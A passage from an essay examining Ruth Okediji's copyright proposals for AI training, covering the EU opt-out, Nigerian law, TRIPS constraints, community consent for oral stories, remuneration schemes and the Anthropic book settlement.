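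Stein may also have to separate training from what a chatbot does afterwards. ChatGPT can fetch web pages to answer a user's question. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training was probably fair use but that reproducing fetched pages probably was not. The news publishers argue that neither is fair use, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). Wikimedia's distinction is sensible, because a reader who gets the substance of an article in an answer has less reason to visit the newspaper, regardless of what the model learned in training.

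### Europe's opt-out and Nigeria's statute

In 2018, Okediji thought Europe was relatively unlikely to adopt an exception for commercial AI research. The European Union adopted one in 2019. Article 4 of its copyright directive allows companies to carry out text and data mining if they have lawful access to the works and the owners have not reserved their rights. An owner who publishes online is supposed to make this reservation in a form that software can read, such as a file with instructions for web crawlers to stay away.

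Legislators wrote Article 4 before chatbots became popular, and lawyers have argued about whether it covers generative AI. According to *To mine or not to mine* (2025), a talk at the software conference FOSDEM, many scholars saw it as a possible legal basis for training without a licence. The EU's 2024 AI Act strengthened their case by requiring developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting copyright holders' reservations under Article 4.

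An opt-out is less all-or-nothing than fair use, because a developer can train on most works freely and negotiate with owners who object. But it favours people who know about it and control their own websites. The recipe blogger may not know that she has to object, and the company hosting her blog may control the file that collectors read. If she doesn't object, developers can use her posts without paying her.

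Okediji has commented on the European approach, though not on Article 4 itself. The Berkman Klein Center's *European AI Act Training Disclosures Expose US Copyright Risks* (2024) quotes her as saying that Europe regulates markets more explicitly on grounds of human welfare, while in the United States "we innovate first and then we figure out the consequences". She was describing a difference in values, which does not show that she would want the United States to adopt the European rule.

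Like most African copyright laws, Nigeria's Copyright Act of 2022 has no exception specifically for text and data mining. It permits fair dealing for purposes such as non-commercial research and private study, and allows transient or incidental copies for limited technical purposes. During consultation on the bill, Dick Kawooya and a co-author supported a broad research exception and urged the government to consider adding one for mining. A university laboratory can reasonably argue that its training is research. A start-up in Lagos that keeps a large collection of novels to build a commercial model has a much weaker case, because its copies are not incidental and their purpose is commercial.

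Even public researchers face some risk of infringing copyright. *The fair dealing/fair use landscape for artificial intelligence innovation and computational research* examines this risk for researchers in Nigeria and South Africa who use data held by public broadcasters. The broadcasters' recordings could be valuable for speech technology in languages with little written material online.

Sag and Yu (2025), in *The Globalization of Copyright Exceptions for AI Training*, argue that countries are converging on rules that allow some training without permission. They name eight jurisdictions in their survey's summary, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and China, and none is African. A company that trains a model in California on Nigerian novels can argue fair use there and then offer the model to customers in Lagos, while a Lagos company that copies the same novels at home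 has to defend itself under Nigerian law.

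## Her proposals on permission, credit, payment and national rules

In 2018 Okediji hoped to fix the kind of legal order that leaves a developer in Lagos worse off than one in California. She complained that policymakers had "tinkered at the margins" of copyright, and she closed her paper with proposals to change copyright's purpose, loosen the treaties and involve a second United Nations agency. She gave each proposal only a paragraph or two and applied none of them to AI training, so readers have to infer what they would mean for a developer or a novelist. She was also unsure how big a change she wanted. Her summary called for "a more radical conception" of global copyright, but in her conclusion she called her suggestions "small nudges".

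### Copyright as a rule against unfair conduct

Okediji wanted copyright to regulate unfair conduct, leave governments free to plan their own economies, and give people access to markets on "competitive, rather than monopolistic, terms". She wanted lawmakers to stop treating it as a code of authors' rights or as a way to create a professional creative class.

Okediji did not define unfair conduct. At present, a novelist who sues an AI developer shows that it copied her book, and the developer then argues that an exception applies. Under a conduct rule, a judge would presumably begin with the developer's behaviour, such as whether it took the book from a pirate library, marketed its product as a replacement for her novels, or signed exclusive deals that keep rivals from using the same texts. The novelist would probably lose the power to forbid training merely because it involves copying, but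 she might gain a claim against a company that floods her genre with imitations, the harm Judge Chhabria described in *Kadrey*. A start-up that bought its books would face less legal risk than a dominant company with exclusive licences.

The novelist would have good reason to be wary of this exchange. She can use a right to refuse before anyone goes to court, but judges would need years of cases to work out what "unfair" means, and few writers can afford to sue.

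### Letting countries differ

The copyright treaties push countries towards common rules. Okediji proposed the opposite, which she called progressive disharmonisation. Differences between national laws would become "a conscious design feature" of the global system, provided that countries compete fairly and use their freedom to promote creativity, participation and access to knowledge. "Progressive" seems to refer to those aims.

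She argued from history that the digital economy grew out of the industries least regulated by harmonised copyright. This is weak evidence, because American technology companies also had plenty of capital and a large home market. She was more persuasive about how badly a uniform law fits different kinds of creative work. Governments have copied laws designed around a single, largely European kind of author into countries where people often create in other ways. She also thought that some digital activities, such as making one company's software work with another's, needed less copyright, while users of online platforms might need more help from copyright law to protect fair use against automated filters.

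Suppose Nigeria let anyone train Nigerian-language models on published novels, while France required a licence. A Nigerian novelist would lose control over training at home but keep it in France. The developer could not easily remove one novel from a finished model for its French customers, whereas a bookseller can withhold one title from French shops. The developer would have to follow the strictest law everywhere, or train in Nigeria and hope that France accepted the model.

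Multinational companies can choose where to train their models, an option small start-ups usually lack. Kretschmer, Meletti and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright and AI in the UK opting-in or opting-out?*, say governments are already competing to offer the most attractive rules for AI development. The European Union has tried to limit the effect of this competition. *Removing Copyright Obstacles to AI Training While Ensuring Author Remuneration* explains that the EU's AI Act seeks to apply the European opt-out wherever training takes place. A Lagos start-up that trained its model lawfully at home might therefore still have to honour European opt-outs before selling it in Paris. Small countries would have less freedom under progressive disharmonisation than Okediji's proposal suggests, because large markets can apply their rules to models trained elsewhere.

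Okediji cited some evidence that legal uncertainty discourages investment. In a 2016 report, 75% of investors said they were uncomfortable investing in businesses with ambiguous legal rules. She also cited a study of an American ruling that allowed a cable company's digital recording service. The study estimated that the ruling brought between $728 million and $1.3 billion of extra investment to American cloud computing companies over two and a half years. But rules can differ between countries and still be clear in each, and the American ruling attracted that investment without any change to a treaty.

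Some African governments want more shared international rules, at least for copyright exceptions. In the Centre on Knowledge Governance's *How copyright can serve people, creativity, development*, Ambassador Qobo supports the African Group's proposal for a new international instrument. He says outdated copyright rules keep African developers from the datasets they need. He also says copyright prevented the digitisation of about 3,500 rare films that a fire at the University of Cape Town later destroyed.

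Okediji's more recent remarks are compatible with such an instrument. In December 2025 she named education, libraries and archives as areas where countries might agree on exceptions. In the library conversation two months earlier, she worried that local control of data could create isolated silos, and hoped for "some multinational convergence, at least on basic principles". In 2018 she criticised trade agreements that made protection for owners compulsory and exceptions for users optional. The most plausible way to combine these views is to require every country to have certain exceptions and leave it free to differ beyond them, though she has not put it that way herself.

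### How much of this TRIPS allows

TRIPS does not define originality, so countries have considerable freedom to set their own standard, but they have less freedom over exceptions. Okediji pointed out that a statement agreed alongside the 1996 WIPO Copyright Treaty lets countries create new exceptions for the digital environment. Those exceptions must still pass the three-step test, so Nigeria could more easily defend an exception for training models in its own languages than one that covered every commercial model.

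Her conduct rule would be much harder to reconcile with TRIPS. The treaty obliges members to give authors an exclusive right of reproduction, so a country could add rules against unfair conduct but could not replace that right with them unless the treaty changed. Members must also generally treat foreign authors no worse than their own, so Nigeria could not allow unlicensed training on foreign novels while protecting Nigerian ones from it.

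Brazil's draft AI bill may test this second limit. It would make developers pay for the works they train on, with larger companies paying more, according to the Centre on Knowledge Governance's *The AI Remuneration Debate*. The bill includes a reciprocity clause. If that means foreign authors would get paid only when their countries pay Brazilian authors, another government could argue that the clause breaks the rule on equal treatment.

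Enforcing TRIPS has become difficult. The WTO's Appellate Body has not been able to hear appeals since 2019, so a losing country can often block a ruling by appealing. Some members joined an arbitration arrangement in 2020, which Lari-Williams (2026) calls a temporary workaround in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*. But governments now risk "non-violation" complaints under TRIPS because a moratorium on them has lapsed, as Gervais (2026) reports in *The TRIPS non-violation moratorium has expired*. These complaints let a country challenge a measure that breaks no rule but deprives that country of a benefit it expected from the agreement. A generous training exception might attract one even if it passed the three-step test.

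Okediji discussed TRIPS again in a Cambridge lecture on 17 March 2026. The abstract published by CIPIL (2026), the university's intellectual property centre, does not mention AI.

### A role for the telecommunications agency

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) is the United Nations agency that negotiates copyright treaties. Okediji called its existing process "pathological" and proposed that WIPO work more closely with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the agency for information and communication technology. She reasoned that online platforms now shape how people make and distribute creative work, so negotiators need to understand how the technology works.

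For AI, the ITU might help to define a standard signal for marking works that developers should not train on. A novelist could then attach one signal to her books instead of learning each company's system, and developers would have one signal to look for. The signal would still have no legal force in a country that allowed training regardless. It is also doubtful that the ITU is the right body, since the Internet Engineering Task Force, an association of engineers, standardised the robots.txt file that many websites already use to turn crawlers away. A second intergovernmental agency would not necessarily give novelists more influence either. Okediji has since expressed dissatisfaction with the existing institutions, saying in Geneva in December 2025 that governments had no working multilateral framework for accountability outside human rights law.

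### Stories that nobody wrote down

Okediji's 2025 conversation with Greg Leppert began with how little of Africa appears in AI training data. Harvard Law School quotes her as saying that the continent had been "so badly misrepresented, not represented, partially represented". Scanning more African books would only partly solve this problem, because text collections leave out what people pass on through speech and practice. She also objected that developers had often taken data from the internet and social media "without the knowledge or permission" of the people using them.

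Okediji wanted more African material in AI systems but also more restraint in collecting it, and these aims are hard to reconcile. She addressed both by emphasizing permission, saying that people who capture a community's stories and data, in whatever medium, should be most concerned with "the permission and the authorization of these communities". She wanted technologists to treat data as the result of a partnership. Harvard Law School's account also recommends attribution, particularly for oral traditions, but does not quote her on this point.

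Suppose a woman in a Yoruba-speaking village tells a tale about a tortoise, and a linguist records it for a collection of African speech. A company later wants to use the collection to train a voice assistant. The woman, as the performer, can usually refuse to be recorded, but her neighbours, whose grandparents told the same tale, usually have no say under copyright.

Okediji would have the linguist ask the community too, but she has not said who can answer on its behalf. The village head might speak for the village, but people tell tortoise tales across a much wider area. Kenya passed a law in 2016 that requires a community's consent for certain uses of its cultural expressions. Even with such a law, somebody has to decide who belongs to the community and who represents it.

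The woman may also be happy to help preserve her language but not want a commercial product to tell the tale in something like her voice. So the linguist should ask about AI training separately and warn her that permission is difficult to withdraw. Even if a company deletes the recording from its collection, it cannot easily remove what a finished model has learned from it.

Storytellers are easier to credit in the collection than in the model's output. The linguist can record the teller's name, her village and the person who taught her the tale, unless the teller prefers to remain anonymous. A chatbot's new tortoise story may draw on thousands of others, and the chatbot cannot reliably identify which ones influenced it. A public list of the collections used for training would be a more realistic way to give credit than attaching a name to every reply.

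Suppose a storyteller in the next village objects to outsiders making money from the tale. If she has a veto, she alone can keep the story out, and the gap that Okediji complained about remains. If each teller controls only her own version, the objection achieves little, because the model still learns the plot from other versions. A council could decide by majority, though it might exclude the women who tell the stories. For a tale that people tell openly, letting each teller decide about her own recording seems the least bad rule. Sacred or secret stories need a stricter rule, because one person's disclosure can defeat everyone else's wishes.

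Lawyers in Nairobi and Pretoria have tried to put some of these ideas into a licence for datasets, called NOODL. According to CIPIT's *Licensing African Datasets to support research & AI in the Global South*, it offers better terms to developers in Africa and the rest of the global South, and lets recognition and benefits flow back to communities. But it binds only people who need a licence, so an American company that obtained the recordings elsewhere and won a fair use case could ignore it.

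An international agreement covering stories looks distant. In May 2024, WIPO members agreed a treaty that requires patent applicants to disclose their use of genetic resources or associated traditional knowledge. Infojustice reports that Wend Wendland, former head of WIPO's traditional knowledge division, thinks a similar treaty on traditional cultural expressions, which include stories, is less likely. Okediji lectured on the 2024 treaty that October. According to the lecture abstract, the treaty's implications for harmonisation contrast with the vision behind TRIPS and threaten a fair allocation of benefits to Indigenous peoples (CIPIL, 2024). A departure from the TRIPS model will therefore not automatically help the communities she is concerned about.

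### Whether communities can be authors again

In Harvard Law School's account of the Leppert conversation, Okediji suggests reimagining authorship and copyright to empower communities. This looks like a reversal, since she urged a shift "away from author-centric copyright regimes" in 2018.

The two positions are closer than they sound, since both reject the lone author as the model for all creative work. Okediji had also warned in 2018 that shared resources, and even the public domain, can produce inequality. On that view, leaving the tortoise tale free for everyone to use would mostly benefit whoever has the computers to exploit it.

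The two positions still conflict over access. A community that can refuse permission has something close to an exclusive right, and its refusal would stop a Lagos start-up as well as a Californian company. The conflict would be smaller if permission were part of the law on unfair conduct. Developers would then have to ask permission, give credit and respect restrictions on secret material, but the community would not own the plot for decades. Okediji has not proposed this, but it would let her keep most of both positions.

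### Who would be paid

Okediji has not, in any known source, proposed that developers pay for training. She came closest on 3 December 2025, at the launch of a research centre in Geneva. The Centre on Knowledge Governance's *Time for an IP Reset for Health, Education, Creativity and TK?* quotes her as saying that intellectual property fails to reward creators generally. Her first example was the people behind the COVID-19 vaccine, who did not receive the royalties. She then reminded the audience of people in developing countries who do painstaking work on AI models "for very little money", and of the models' environmental impact.

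According to Infojustice, Okediji did not think it would be enough to "re-divide the pie" to give artists a larger share. She blamed the private arrangements that the system is built around, and suggested that the centre study competition law. The centre also credits her with proposing research on how to hold large firms accountable, possibly through a new instrument on collecting digital royalties or a different way of funding incentives. She did not choose between these suggestions. At the same event, Brazil's ambassador to the WTO, Guilherme Patriota, called for individual creators to have a right to remuneration. She echoed his criticism of inequality but did not endorse that right in the published remarks.

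The legal scholar Christophe Geiger would replace Europe's opt-out with a statutory remuneration right, under which developers could train commercial generative AI on protected works without permission but would have to pay. In *Elaborating a Human Rights Friendly Copyright Framework For Generative AI* (2024), he argues that human rights law protects authors' material interests, so commercial users owe them adequate payment unless there is a strong reason otherwise. In a June 2025 talk, he said the opt-out fails authors because publishers and producers have more bargaining power. The Centre on Knowledge Governance reports that under his proposal the money would therefore go directly to creators.

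Geiger's plan would avoid the all-or-nothing choice that Okediji criticised in fair use. The novelist would be paid but could no longer refuse permission. The harder problem would be dividing the money. A flat rate per work would pay as much for a haiku as for an encyclopaedia, payment by length would encourage padding, and nobody can yet reliably measure how much one novel contributed to a large model.

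Rebecca Tushnet objects to using copyright to make developers pay. She told Harvard Magazine that rejecting fair use would transfer money to large copyright owners such as Thomson Reuters and Warner but do little for artists. Even if these companies shared a one-off payment with current authors, she expects future contracts to offer nothing extra for AI training, or only tiny sums like the Spotify payments musicians complain about. She follows Cory Doctorow and Rebecca Giblin in arguing that artists lack market power rather than rights. She also warns that if courts recognised a market for training licences, owners could demand fees for uses that are now free, including criticism.

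Her objection applies most strongly to ordinary licensing, in which a publisher negotiates with a developer and the author's share depends on the author's contract. Geiger's direct payments would avoid much of this objection, provided authors could not sign away their right to them. Kretschmer and colleagues propose a middle course, in which publishers and producers would still negotiate licences but the law would guarantee authors, artists and performers a share of the revenue. Under either plan, a powerful publisher could still offer a smaller advance because it knew the author would receive another payment.

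The Anthropic settlement is one example of how a large sum reaches authors and publishers. A federal judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026 to payments of about $3,000 per book. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Authors and publishers of trade books divide the award, according to Publishers Weekly's *Judge Gives Preliminary Approval to Anthropic Settlement* (2025), so a novelist would receive about $1,500 under an equal split. The first instalment would be about 70% of each award, or roughly $1,050 for the novelist, and payments were expected to begin in the week of 23 November, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, in November 2026.

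That is better for authors than Tushnet's prediction about licensing, but it came from a supervised class action over pirated books and is not a price for training. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) explains that authors gave up only claims about Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the listed works up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over what its models produce and over future copying. Anthropic told the court that it had not used the two pirate collections to train any commercially released language model.

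The settlement's administrators had a list of books and could often tell from publishing contracts who owned what, an advantage that a payment scheme for oral stories would lack. If an author and publisher disagree about their shares, a court-appointed official can decide. Only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time were eligible, which excluded many foreign authors. The woman who told the tortoise tale has no book to register, and Geiger's scheme would pay her only if the law treated her as an author or extended the payment to performers.
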